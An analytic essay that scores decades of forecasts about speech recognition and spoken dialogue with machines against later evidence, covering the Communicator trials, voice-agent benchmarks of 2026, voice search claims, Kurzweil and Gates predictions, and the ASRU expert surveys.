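From the 1970s until well into the 2010s, most forecasters pictured spoken conversation with machines as a four-stage pipeline. A recogniser turned the caller's speech into words. An interpreter turned the words into a request that a computer could act on, such as a flight from Boston to Denver on Tuesday. A dialogue manager kept track of what the caller had said and chose the next step, such as asking for a missing date or searching the timetable. The last stage worded the reply and spoke it.

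### Why errors multiply

Each stage works on the output of the one before it, so an early mistake tends to spoil everything that follows. If each of the four stages handles 90% of the caller's turns correctly and their errors are independent, the system gets 0.9⁴, or 66%, of turns right. A five-turn call has no mistakes only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). To get 90% of turns right, every stage would need to be 97.4% accurate.

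This arithmetic leaves out recovery. If the system noticed every failure and gave the caller two more attempts at each turn, the same faulty components would get 96% of turns right and complete 81% of five-turn calls. Fraser had made much the same argument for SUNDIAL. A forecast about conversation therefore needs estimates of both the accuracy of each stage and how well the system recovers from errors.

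### A trip in ten minutes

DARPA's Communicator programme tested the pipeline with a demanding "challenge problem". In it, a traveller is driving to Denver airport on a Friday night and must attend meetings in San Diego, Miramar and Monterey the following week. The traveller pulls over, books flights, a car and hotels by voice, discovers a conflict in the schedule, and dictates an email about it to the group. This should take ten minutes.

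*DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) describes two trials. In 2000, recruited callers made 662 calls to nine systems over a few days. They worked from a table of trip details and tended to read out the entries, giving unnatural answers such as "Wednesday, October 11th, 2000". In 2001, frequent travellers made 1,242 calls to eight systems over six months, using a free telephone number. They listened to a recorded description of each assigned trip and earned a bonus for completing an itinerary. More than half of the calls were about trips they intended to make.

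Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues report in *DARPA Communicator* that 18.6% of the 2001 calls achieved nothing, 55.9% produced only a flight itinerary, and 25.5% produced flights, a car and a hotel. These figures are based largely on what callers said they had completed. By the researchers' counts, 560 calls needed a car or hotel, so at most 57% of those fully succeeded.

The evidence is weak for the researchers' conclusion that the programme had achieved its goal, which they based on complex trips taking less than ten minutes on average. Two of the eight systems could not book cars or hotels, which kept their calls short. Callers used speech alone, whereas the challenge problem included a screen and a pointing device. The assigned trips also had no schedule conflict to discover and no email to dictate. Walker, Aberdeen and Sanders (2002), in *2000 Communicator Evaluation*, themselves distinguish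 the "original vision" from the research that followed. The fairest verdict is that the systems handled a simplified version of the problem about half the time.

The trials are more useful as a test of the idea that errors multiply. Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002), in *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data*, report that the median word error rate per call fell from 24.2% in 2000 to 17.3% in 2001. Ten extra percentage points of word errors went with a drop in task completion of about nine points in 2000 and about seven in 2001. They attribute the smaller drop to better strategies for completing tasks despite misheard words. Systems with the same word error rate also completed different shares of tasks, and word errors explained only about a tenth of the variation between calls. Recognition accuracy alone would therefore have been a poor basis for forecasting how well these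 systems worked.

Communicator doesn't seem to have impressed the wider field. In the 1997 ASRU survey, the median respondent expected automatic airline booking by telephone to be the norm by 2007. In 2003, two years after the second Communicator trial, the median answer had moved to 2010, and the share answering "never" had risen from 5% to 14%.

### Siri, Duplex and the Alexa Prize

Apple launched Siri in 2011. Moore and Marxer link products like it to the greater confidence in the 2015 survey, in which the median predicted wait for the original twelve statements to come true was 10 years, down from 19 in 2009. But Siri was a poor test of conversation because most requests, such as setting an alarm, took a single turn, which gave errors little chance to build up.

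Google's Duplex, demonstrated in May 2018, came closer. It telephoned a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings, using a realistic voice that said "um", and the people who answered gave no sign of noticing that it was a machine. Google said Duplex could handle only the few narrow tasks it was trained for. A year later the company told *The New York Times* that a human caller started about a quarter of the calls and that people had to step in on about 15% of the rest, which leaves roughly 64% that the machine handled alone. Verbmobil and the train-timetable systems had also depended on a narrow subject, so Duplex showed more progress in synthetic voices than in open conversation.

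The Alexa Prize tested open conversation. In 2016 Amazon offered a university $1 million if its students could build a "socialbot" that talked coherently and engagingly about popular topics for 20 minutes. The 2017 winner, a University of Washington team, had conversations averaging 10 minutes 22 seconds in the final and scored 3.17 out of 5. Nobody won the million dollars in the first four contests. People knew they were talking to machines, so the ten-minute average doesn't show that a machine could pass as a person for that long.

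A consumer product now performs Duplex's narrow task. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), paying subscribers can have Grok Bot call businesses, negotiate bills and book appointments. The subscriber is legally responsible for the calls.

### How language models replaced the middle of the pipeline

SUNDIAL's planners expected dialogue management to be the hard part, but large language models made most of that work unnecessary. These neural networks learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and are then trained to answer helpfully. A developer describes the job in ordinary English and lists the functions the model may use, such as "block a card" or "look up an address". At each turn the model receives the whole conversation so far and produces either a reply or a function call.

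If a caller says, "I've lost my card and I fly on Friday," the model can call the function that blocks the card, read the result, and ask whether a replacement would arrive at the home address in time. Nobody has to write a rule connecting lost cards with travel dates. The model interprets the caller and manages the dialogue in a single step. It learns to do this mainly from written text, which is abundant.

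At first developers connected the language model to a separate speech recogniser and a separate synthetic voice. Newer speech-to-speech models take in and produce sound without writing a transcript in between. Some are full-duplex, meaning they listen while they speak and can stop when someone interrupts.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, found that the meaning of what these systems say no longer reveals that they are machines. They asked people to rate conversations with nine speech-to-speech systems on 18 qualities. The systems scored close to people for logical coherence and for remembering what the speaker had said earlier, although the conversations lasted only 20 to 60 seconds. Pierce's condition of 1969 seems to have been roughly right for conversation, though not for dictation, since useful open-ended talk arrived with models that have a broad command of English.

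AI systems are still considerably less capable in voice than in text. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, gave voice systems 278 customer-service tasks from an existing text test, such as exchanging a purchase or changing a flight. Software played the customer, and a system completed a task only if it left the company's database in the right state and told the customer what it should. Sierra, the company behind the test, adds a figure in its update, *𝜏-voice*, for a text model that does not reason before it answers.

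| System and conditions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Best text models, with reasoning | About 85% |
| Strong text model, without reasoning | 54% |
| Best voice system, early 2026, clear line and American accent | 51% |
| Best voice system, early 2026, noise, varied accents and interruptions | 38% |
| Best voice system, April 2026 | 67% |

On a clear line, the best voice system of early 2026 did nearly as well as the text model that answered without reasoning, so it probably trailed the best text models mostly because it didn't reason. Noise, accents and interruptions lowered its score by a further 13 points. This breakdown is rough because the rows compare different models, but later results support it. An xAI voice model that reasons scored the 67%, raising the best voice score by 29 points in about two months.

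The components of the old pipeline still sometimes limit the result. In *DuplexWorld*, Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial voice systems on simulated telephone calls and found that they misheard about one spoken credential in six. Even the most accurate system misheard 10.4% of them. If a bank asks for two credentials and the errors are independent, that system would hear both correctly at the first attempt about 80% of the time.

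### Timing

People in conversation usually answer each other within a fraction of a second. The pipeline's planners knew speed mattered but mostly treated it as a question of computing power. With reasoning models, delay has become a trade-off between speed and answer quality. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from May 2026, reports that at its lowest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to start speaking and scored 71.8% on a set of spoken reasoning questions. At a high setting, it took 2.33 seconds and scored 96.6%. Even the faster setting was too slow for conversation, which works best with delays under half a second.

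A machine also has to speak at the right time. Ray and colleagues describe a simulated call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle in which the agent interrupted the customer's first sentence. Later it stopped when the customer interrupted, then said nothing for five seconds. It also answered when the customer said "Give me a moment" to somebody else.

No company's system did well on every measure. OpenAI's was the quickest, at 0.90 seconds, and always responded, but it correctly handled sounds and remarks not meant for it only 6% of the time. xAI's completed the most tasks but interrupted customers the most. Accents lowered xAI's score on a clear line by 38% and had almost no effect on Google's, so an average across systems is a poor guide to what a particular caller would experience.

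A system can also score well on conversational behavior without being useful, since one that does very little rarely interrupts anyone. In Bhosale and colleagues' tests, Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic was the best at ignoring distractions and decent at taking turns, yet it completed about 1% of tasks. The Alexa Prize had the opposite difficulty, because its judges rated the quality of the conversation and there was no task to complete.

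Conversation is harder still with more speakers. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of two to seven people sharing one voice assistant, such as a family in a car with a parent who must reach the airport by 10:00 and a child who wants to stop at a park. A session succeeds only if the assistant handles everyone's requests properly and reveals no one's private information. The best commercial systems of November 2026 succeeded in 62% of sessions without access to other software and 65% with it. Models that anyone can download stayed below 20%.

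Lin and colleagues then separated overlapping voices for one of the downloadable models and labelled who was speaking and what they meant. Its success rate rose by more than half, but 69% of sessions still failed. So better speech perception would solve only part of the problem, at least for that model.

### Ten minutes on the telephone without noticing

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The closest ASRU statement is about talking to a machine on the telephone for ten minutes without noticing that it is a machine. The table gives Moore and Marxer's median dates for this and three related statements, with the share answering "never" in brackets.

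| Statement, shortened | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute telephone chat without realising | 2050 (30%) | 2050 (34%) | 2050 (36%) | 2035 (5%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Telephones answered by a machine that finds out why the caller is ringing | Not asked | 2015 (10%) | 2020 (8%) | 2027 (5%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Telephones that translate between callers | Not asked | 2030 (6%) | 2040 (11%) | 2035 (0%) | 2034 (0%) |
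| Voice translation as good as a human interpreter's | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 (15%) | 2036 (0%) |

The predicted date for the ten-minute chat stayed at 2050 for twelve years, then moved to 2035 and, in 2021, to 2030. Moore and Marxer presume that large language models and realistic synthetic speech explain the rise in expectations by 2021. That fits the move to 2030, but the larger move to 2035 came before large language models existed. Deep learning's success in speech recognition is a likelier cause of that one. Because there were so few respondents in 2021, the move from 2035 to 2030 could be chance.

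The experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They recorded 28 people talking with nine systems, in English or Chinese, and mixed these recordings with conversations between people. Players of an online game judged whether the second speaker in each recording was human, making 2,968 judgements by September 2025. Players mistook the machines for people between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

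Several features of the design helped the machines. The researchers told some systems to act as a friend or a parent, discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine, and evened out the pauses so that slow answers would not give a machine away. They also left out many human conversations with interruptions. However, the players were listening for a machine, whereas the person in the ASRU statement is just chatting, and the staff who took Duplex's calls had no reason to be suspicious.

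Whether listeners can tell a machine from a person depends more on whether the conversation is live than on how the synthetic voice sounds. In *Can You Tell It's AI? (2026)*, participants heard 16 excerpts from scam calls, some recorded by people and some generated by AI. They did worse than chance at telling them apart, and often thought the human recordings were artificial. The speech in those excerpts could be prepared in advance. In Li and colleagues' test, scripted conversations performed by speech synthesisers also passed more often than most of the live systems.

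The scam-call result also bears on a forecast in the 2016 survey by AI Impacts. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2026 a machine could read a passage aloud well enough that an expert listener couldn't tell it from a voice actor. In February 2023, Levermore judged that machines could not yet do this. Ordinary listeners now can't tell machine voices from human ones in short clips, but the survey specified experts, so the milestone is close but not clearly met.

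The ten-minute statement has probably come true if "possible" means that a machine can fool one trusting caller. If it means fooling most callers on any subject, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is against it, because the best system passed less than a third of the time in conversations of under a minute. Those recordings date from 2025 or earlier, and voice systems have improved a lot since, but the public is also getting better at recognizing them. In Li and colleagues' game, players who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least. The 2021 median forecast of 2030 still looks reasonable, and 2050 looks much too late.

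### Banking by telephone

Respondents to the 2016 survey also estimated when a machine would provide telephone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more. The examples were helping a customer order a replacement card and explaining part of the bank's website. The median estimates were 3 years for a 10% chance (2019), 6 years for 50% (2022) and 10 years for 90% (2026).

Levermore judged the milestone unmet in February 2023, but this added only 0.01 to the experts' squared error on the question. He allowed a year for a laboratory to build the system, so he checked the forecast at 5.5 years, just short of the six-year mark, and again counted it as 10%. Half a year later, the miss would have added 0.25. At the ten-year mark it adds 0.81, so if the milestone is still unmet now, it would be one of the experts' worst misses.

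Simulated banking calls suggest the milestone is still some way off. In tests that Bhosale and colleagues published in August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 67% of travel calls but 20% of banking calls. Google's system completed 21% of the banking calls. xAI's system did best on them, but it had only about a 51% chance of completing a given call at least once in three attempts.

These calls were harder than the survey's examples because the simulated customers called after self-service had already refused them, and the system could not transfer them to a person. They were easier in other ways because the callers spoke synthetic English and were more patient than real ones. The survey's proposed comparison was with human operators on the same calls, but these results cover only machines. Human operators make mistakes too, but they are very unlikely to fail four calls in five.

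Banks are nevertheless putting such systems to work. In Japan, docomo SMTB Net Bank began using AI agents for telephone and chat enquiries in September 2026 (ケータイ Watch, *ドコモSMTBネット銀行、電話・チャット横断の顧客応対AIを稼働開始*, 2026). The Canadian bank BMO is promoting AI agents for card services (PYMNTS, *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%*, 2026). South Korean banks are competing to combine telephone conversations with screens on the customer's phone (류, *은행 AI 상담, 전화·화면으로…'멀티모달 금융창구' 경쟁*, 2026). A screen also lets the customer type an account number instead of saying it, which avoids misheard credentials.

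A launch shows that a bank finds the service worth running, which is a much lower standard than matching its staff. Bank of America uses AI differently, to assist representatives who still do the talking. *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that more than 18,000 of them have a tool that summarises why the customer is calling and suggests what to do next. The bank says calls are nearly a minute shorter.

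As of December 2026, the milestone appears unmet for the full range of calls, though it has probably been met for simple ones such as ordering a card. The experts' 50% date of 2022 was too early. Their 90% date is harder to judge because Levermore's one-year allowance puts the final check around the middle of 2027. The best score on the τ-Voice tasks rose from 30% to 67% in the eight months to April 2026, so the milestone could still be met by then. Even so, experts who were 90% sure in 2016 should not have needed the extra year.

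### Telephones that answer and translate

Ray Kurzweil had predicted that telephones would do both of these things in the 2000s. In 2018, Google released a feature on its Pixel phones that asks unknown callers for a name and a reason for calling, then shows the answer to the owner. Apple added a similar feature to the iPhone in 2025. Speech researchers' median forecast in the 2003 survey was 2015, about three years early. By 2021 the median had moved to 2030, although the Pixel feature was already three years old. Respondents may have wanted a machine that could hold a real conversation and judge how urgent a call was, or they may have read "telephones are answered" as most telephones.

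The statement about translating telephones has the same ambiguity. Microsoft released a preview of Skype Translator for spoken English and Spanish in December 2014. A year later the median respondent still gave 2035 for telephones that let two people talk without a common language. These experts almost certainly knew about Skype Translator, so they must have wanted better translation, more languages or wider use than the statement mentions. Samsung put two-way translation of ordinary phone calls into its Galaxy S24 in January 2024. Read literally, then, the statement came true by 2024 at the latest, ten years before the median forecast made in 2021 and about fifteen years after Kurzweil's date.

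Live translation has since become faster and now covers more languages. In May 2026 OpenAI released a model that translates speech from more than 70 languages into 13 while keeping up with the speaker, according to its *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). Verbmobil's prototype had lagged far behind the speaker. But a telephone call has to work in both directions, so each caller needs one of the 13 output languages, which allows 78 language pairs. Speakers of the other languages could be understood but would hear the replies in a foreign language.

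Equalling a human interpreter is a much stronger claim, and a list of languages can't settle it. The median forecast was 2050 in the 2015 survey and 2036 in the 2021 survey. Respondents to the 2016 survey considered a lower standard for written text, translation about as good as an untrained bilingual person's, and gave it a 50% chance by 2023. Levermore judged it unmet in February 2023, though he was again checking before the median date. To resolve the ASRU statement, bilingual judges would have to compare recordings of the same conversations interpreted by people and by machines, without knowing which was which. The choice of judges would also matter, as it did with GALE's two groups of editors.

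## How did forecasts of everyday use compare with what people did?

Translating telephones arrived about ten years before speech researchers expected them, but forecasts of how much people would use speech in daily life were usually too optimistic. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Ray Kurzweil made several of these forecasts. From 2016, marketers spread another, that half of all searches would be by voice in 2020, often without knowing who had made it.

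### Gates and the keyboard

In *The Road Ahead* (1995), quoted in Elon University's database of predictions, Gates wrote that within ten years a computer would be able to decipher an arbitrary sentence. He was roughly right if "decipher" means transcribe, since dictation programs could handle most clearly spoken sentences by 2005, but much too early if it means understand.

*Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition* (Schreiber, 2006) quotes Gates as saying in October 1997 that within ten years speech would become "a standard part of the interface" alongside the keyboard and mouse. Gates could help bring this about through Microsoft, which released Windows Vista to the public in January 2007 with dictation and voice commands included. Speech did become a standard feature of new computers, but most people kept typing.

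Gates (2008) made a forecast that is easier to check in *College Tour*, a talk at Carnegie Mellon University, where he said that in five years people would do more searches by speech than with the keyboard. Press reports exaggerated this. CBS News used the headline *Microsoft Says Goodbye To Keyboards*, and Speech Technology's *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech* reported that people would discard their keyboards. In the transcript, Gates says he is not predicting that the keyboard will go away. He also jokes that computer scientists had missed the date for good speech recognition by only "a couple of decades or so".

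His evidence was weak. He cited Microsoft's Tellme software, which handled the vast majority of directory assistance requests in the United States. But people who phoned directory assistance had chosen to make a call, where talking was the natural way to ask, so their behaviour was a poor guide to what people would do with a keyboard in front of them.

The forecast was due to come true by February 2013, and it did not. In May 2016 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that 20% of queries on its mobile app and on Android phones were voice searches, according to Search Engine Land's *Google says 20 percent of mobile queries are voice searches*. DW's *Google gets louder on voice-activated tech* adds that mobile devices accounted for half of Google's queries. If hardly anyone searched by voice on a computer, speech made up about 10% of all Google queries, three years after Gates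 expected it to pass 50%. Google was launching a voice-controlled speaker at the same event, so it had no reason to understate the figure.

The share may not have been rising. In September 2010 another Google executive, Eric Schmidt, had said that 25% of Android searches in the US were by voice. The two figures cover different groups of users, so they don't prove a decline, but they don't support a forecast of rapid growth either.

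Gates made a similar forecast in November 2023. IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Says AI Will Change How People Interact With Computers* reports his view that within five years people will tell a phone or computer what they want instead of using different apps. The five years end in late 2028, and the forecast is vaguer than the 2008 one because someone can "tell" a computer something by typing.

### Half of all searches

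The voice-search claim began with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. VentureBeat (2014) reported that he said in a talk that September that 50% of queries would be "on speech or images" in five years. At the time, speech accounted for one in ten Baidu queries. Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* quotes a *Fast Company* article from the same month, in which the forecast was conditional on progress continuing at its current rate.

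| Date | Source | Kind of search | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Ng | Speech or images | 2019 |
| June 2016 | Mary Meeker's annual internet report, in one summary | Voice or images | 2020 |
| June 2016 | The same report, in another summary | Images or speech | "In five years", so 2021 |
| November 2016 | A tweet crediting the research firm comScore | Voice only | 2020 |

Meeker, a venture capital analyst, was repeating Ng's forecast. Netimperative (2016) gave the deadline as 2020, a year later than Ng's. The summary that infoDOCKET (2016) passed on kept the phrase "in five years", which made the five years appear to start in 2016. By November, a tweet that Edit reproduces left out image search and named comScore as the source.

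Clark, a search marketing specialist, asked comScore about the prediction in January 2020. The firm replied that it had never published it and pointed to Ng. SISTRIX did not find the figure in comScore's study of voice technology either.

The voice-only version of Ng's forecast clearly failed. Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S* covers a conversational form of search that ought to suit speech, because the average query is three times as long as a traditional one. In 2026 a little over one in six of these queries used voice, images or video. Voice alone must have had a smaller share, and image queries were among the fastest-growing types. On this evidence, even Ng's original version, which included images, would be far from true.

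His forecast may have concerned only Baidu, and Clark gives no Baidu figure for 2019. Critics objected that China was a special case because typing Chinese on a phone is awkward, and MIT Technology Review (2016) made the same point about small touch screens. This difficulty may matter less than the critics supposed, since Baidu's 10% in 2014 is about the same as the estimate for Google in 2016.

*How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026) has already distorted the newer figure in a similar way, presenting it as a share of all American searches. The report it summarises gives the figure for AI Mode only.

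### Market forecasts

Market researchers usually forecast sales rather than the number of users. Speech Technology's *The 2022 State of Speech Engines* (2022) reports a forecast by the research firm IDC that the conversational AI software market would grow from $2.2 billion in 2020 to $7.9 billion in 2025, or about 29% a year. IDC expected the growth to come from speech recognition, synthetic speech, machine translation and other language software.

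Whether IDC's forecast was accurate depends on what counts as conversational AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its revenue alone exceeded $7.9 billion in 2025. If chat assistants count, the forecast was far too low, for a reason that had little to do with speech. If they don't, we could judge the forecast only from a later IDC count that used the old definition.

Such firms' forecasts of behaviour are easier to judge. Edit cites one by Gartner, another research firm, that people would do 30% of their web browsing without a screen by 2020. The actual share was far lower.

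### Kurzweil and the researchers

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking. The prediction appeared twice in his book, in slightly different words. When he assessed his own predictions in *How My Predictions Are Faring* in October 2010, he rated one version "wrong" and the other "partially correct", although he conceded for both that most text was not dictated.

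In the "partially correct" version, Kurzweil also predicted that keyboards would still be in use and that dictation software would be far more accurate than human transcribers. He was right about keyboards but wrong about accuracy, since machines were still several years from matching professional transcribers on telephone calls. His main argument for partial credit was that a dictation app for the iPhone had become popular in December 2009. He also gave himself partial credit for predicting that spoken interfaces would be "ubiquitous", arguing that the capabilities existed. In both cases he counted a correct forecast of capability as a partly correct forecast of adoption.

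Kurzweil judged 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) correct or essentially correct. Armstrong, in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, recalls an earlier assessment that found roughly as many of them wrong as right. In 2010, Kurzweil forecast that most text "may plausibly" come from speech within ten years. Most text still did not come from speech by 2020, but a forecast worded so cautiously is hard to call wrong.

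In the ASRU surveys, speech researchers responded to some of Kurzweil's predictions. The table gives the median answers that Moore and Marxer reported, with the share answering "never" in brackets. It also includes two statements about search that did not come from Kurzweil.

| Statement, shortened | Kurzweil | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most text comes from continuous speech recognition | 2009 | 2100 (47%) | Never (56%) | 2050 (21%) | 2050 (5%) |
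| Most interaction with computers is by gesture and spoken conversation | 2019 | 2053 (37%) | 2100 (48%) | 2045 (15%) | 2050 (5%) |
| Most searching on mobile phones is by speech | No date | Not asked | 2025 (26%) | 2025 (11%) | 2042 (5%) |
| Speech replaces text-based web search | No date | Not asked | Not asked | 2061 (44%) | 2050 (10%) |

In 2009, the year Kurzweil's forecast about text was due to come true, most respondents thought it never would. They were much more accurate than he was about the next decade, though nobody can yet check their later dates. The result for gestures is less clear. If tapping and swiping count as gestures, Kurzweil was right about that half of the statement by 2019, but spoken conversation with computers was still a minor activity.

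The researchers did badly on the one statement in the table whose median date has passed. In both 2009 and 2015, they expected most searching on mobile phones to be by speech in 2025. Google's figures for 2016 and 2026 make it very unlikely that this happened, and the 2021 respondents moved the date to 2042. Experts in speech recognition therefore made the same mistake as Gates.

### Products on the researchers' list

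The ASRU statements about particular products have a mixed record.

| Statement, shortened | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | True from about 2007 |
| Most automated telephone lines accept speech | Unclear |
| TV captions are automatic and pervasive | Pervasive in many countries, only partly automatic |
| Voice recognition is commonly available at home | True from about 2018 |
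| Booking flights by voice over the telephone is the norm | False |
| Voice control in cars is as common as power windows | Probably true of new cars |
| Machines transcribe public proceedings | True in some places, often with human editors |

Researchers seem to have read some of these statements more strictly than the wording requires. Windows Vista put dictation on most new PCs in 2007, yet the median answer in 2009 was that this would happen in 2015. They may have counted only dictation that people used, or dictation that worked well.

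Captioning and transcription are partly automated. YouTube has captioned videos automatically since 2009, but many broadcasters have relied on people who type live captions or repeat the speaker's words clearly for speech recognition software. Japan's House of Representatives has used speech recognition to draft its records since 2011, and editors correct the drafts. Many courts elsewhere still employ stenographers.

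Airline booking is the clearest failure, mainly because travellers moved to websites, where they can compare prices and times on a screen, and less because speech technology was poor. The share of researchers answering "never" rose from 5% in 1997 to 41% in 2015, which suggests that many had noticed this shift. The share was back at 5% in 2021, but that survey was much smaller.

### Why people kept typing

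In CIO's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition*, Ng said that speech recognition was about 95% accurate and that reaching 99% or better would take people from barely using it to using it all the time. This is plausible because, if errors are independent, a 20-word message has no errors 36% of the time at 95% accuracy (0.95²⁰) and 82% of the time at 99%.

But speech can be quicker than typing even when some words come out wrong. Stanford News' *Smartphone speech recognition can write text messages three times faster* describes an experiment in which 32 people aged 19 to 32 entered about 100 everyday phrases on an iPhone by speaking and by typing. Half worked in English and half in Mandarin, and speech was about three times as fast. In the following invented example, a 20-word message takes 30 seconds to type and each wrong word takes 10 seconds to fix.

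| Word error rate | Speaking | Correcting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 s | 30 s | 40 s |
| 10% | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s |
| 5% | 10 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| 1% | 10 s | 2 s | 12 s |

On these assumptions, speech beats typing once the error rate is under 10%, a level that good systems had reached for clear speech by 2016. The example leaves out the time spent checking the text and the harm when the sender misses a mistake. In the Stanford experiment, people entered phrases from a standard library, so they never had to work out what to say while speaking. Ng may still be partly right, because the best streaming system in the 2026 test of dictated messages got 3.9% of words wrong, well short of 99% accuracy. But accuracy alone can't explain why people typed when speaking would already have saved them time.

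Forecasters also assumed that typing on small devices would stay unpleasant. Jim Larson, a consultant quoted by Speech Technology in 2008, joked that people would soon have to put a finger in a pencil sharpener to hit the keys. Kurzweil argued in 2010 that pocket-sized computers created demand for dictation because they lacked easy keyboards. Then screens grew, phones began correcting typing mistakes and search engines began completing queries after a few letters. Gates had praised the iPhone's touch screen in the same 2008 talk in which he predicted that speech would overtake the keyboard in search.

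Speech also has social drawbacks. Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) objected within a day of the talk that typing lets people work without disturbing colleagues or revealing what they are doing. A reader imagined an office with 200 people all talking to their computers. Better recognition helps with this only if it lets people speak very quietly, and some recent systems handle whispering fairly well.

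People did not foresee their own habits either. Moore, Li and Liao gave ordinary people two questionnaires, one adapted from the ASRU survey and one about the speech technology they knew and used. Respondents were optimistic about the technology but still preferred typing. A forecaster in 2016 would have learned more from people's current habits than from their expectations.

### Uses that arrived early or unannounced

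Smart speakers spread faster than researchers expected. Amazon began selling the Echo, a speaker that people control by voice, in late 2014. A year later, the median ASRU respondent did not expect voice recognition to be commonly available at home until 2022. By 2018, such speakers were reaching mainstream audiences, according to Reuters Institute's *The Future of Voice and the Implications for News*, which drew on research in the United States, Britain and Germany. Moore and Marxer call the emergence of these speakers a surprise. The closest statement on the 2009 list described people controlling home appliances by speaking to a mobile phone.

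The reasons for typing mostly don't apply to a speaker in a kitchen. The user's hands may be busy, no strangers are listening, and an error means hearing the wrong song. The Reuters Institute also found that most use was basic and that more complex tasks frustrated people, so a forecast that people would hold conversations with their speakers would have been wrong in 2018.

Automatic meeting notes are a bigger omission. None of the 30 ASRU statements mentions them, and the closest one concerns courts, inquiries and parliaments. By 2026 the main video-meeting services could all transcribe and summarise a meeting. Matt Thompson, then at the American broadcaster NPR, came closer than the researchers. Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?* quotes his 2010 forecast that automatic transcription would "in the near future" become "fast, free, and decent".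 That had happened by 2022 at the latest, when OpenAI released Whisper for anyone to download, but twelve years is longer than "near future" suggests.

Automatic meeting notes spread easily because nobody had to give up typing to use them. The participants were already talking, and most meetings would otherwise have had only a few scribbled lines or no record at all. Readers can also tolerate errors in rough notes that would be embarrassing in a letter.

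These transcripts make the forecast about text harder to judge. Kurzweil wrote about dictation software, not meeting recorders, but the ASRU version is only about whether speech recognition creates most text. Automatic transcription of meetings, calls and videos produces a great deal of text that nobody set out to write. If that text counts, the median date of 2050 could turn out to be too late, although the text that language models now write reduces speech recognition's share.

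## How well calibrated were speech researchers as a group?

Many of the dates quoted so far come from the ASRU surveys. Individually, the answers look too cautious about translating telephones and far off about booking flights. Scoring them together shows whether the researchers as a group leaned early or late, and whether their median answer was reliable. The surveys suit this purpose because Moore asked researchers about the same twelve statements five times in 24 years.

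### How Moore ran the surveys

*Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) describes the first two rounds. Moore gave attendees a sheet of statements with the instruction "Insert the year in which you estimate the statement will become true", or an X for "never". The forms were anonymous, though people could add their names if they were willing to comment in the open discussion. He compiled the answers and presented them during the workshop.

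The 1997 workshop came at a hopeful time. Dragon Systems had released the first commercial program for dictating continuous speech that April, and IBM had followed in June. The attendees still gave gloomy forecasts, and they kept the forecasts out of print because they feared how funding agencies would react. They had filled in their forms before discussing publication, so they had less reason to shade their dates than a contractor bidding for ARPA's money, which is mildly reassuring for a test of calibration.

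Moore and Marxer write that attendees felt more secure about voicing their opinions in 2003. But the share of respondents willing to be named fell from 22% to 4%.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead | "Never" answers | Willing to be named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% | 22% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% | 4% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% | 21% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% | 11% |
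| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% | 62% |

These figures cover only the original twelve statements. Moore and his colleagues added eight in 2003, six in 2009 and four in 2015. Just under half of the attendees returned a form in each of the first two rounds, so even the early results can't be taken as the view of the whole workshop.

The researchers grew more pessimistic for twelve years and then much more optimistic. Two of the twelve statements exaggerate the pessimism because they are closer to jokes than to forecasts. One is that there is no more need for speech research, and the other is that people lose so much work time to hoarseness from talking all day that they buy keyboards. In 1997 these two accounted for 60% of all the "never" answers. Without them, the share answering "never" still rises and then falls, but at about half the level, with 8%, 13%, 17%, 8% and under 1% in the five surveys.

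The instruction to "estimate" a year is vague, and this affects scoring. Respondents might have given the most likely year, the year by which they thought the event was as likely as not, or a year by which they felt fairly sure it would happen. For a hard problem, these can be decades apart. The usual test of calibration assumes the second meaning, but nobody told the respondents that.

### The receding date

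The table below gives the median answers for the ten statements for which most respondents gave a date in every survey. The last column shows how far the median moved between 1997 and 2021.

| Statement, shortened | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 | Shift in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 | +20 |
| Most automated telephone lines accept speech | 2002 | 2008 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 | +19 |
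| TV captions are automatic and pervasive | 2010 | 2012 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | +15 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 | +15 |
| Booking flights by voice is the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 | +23 |
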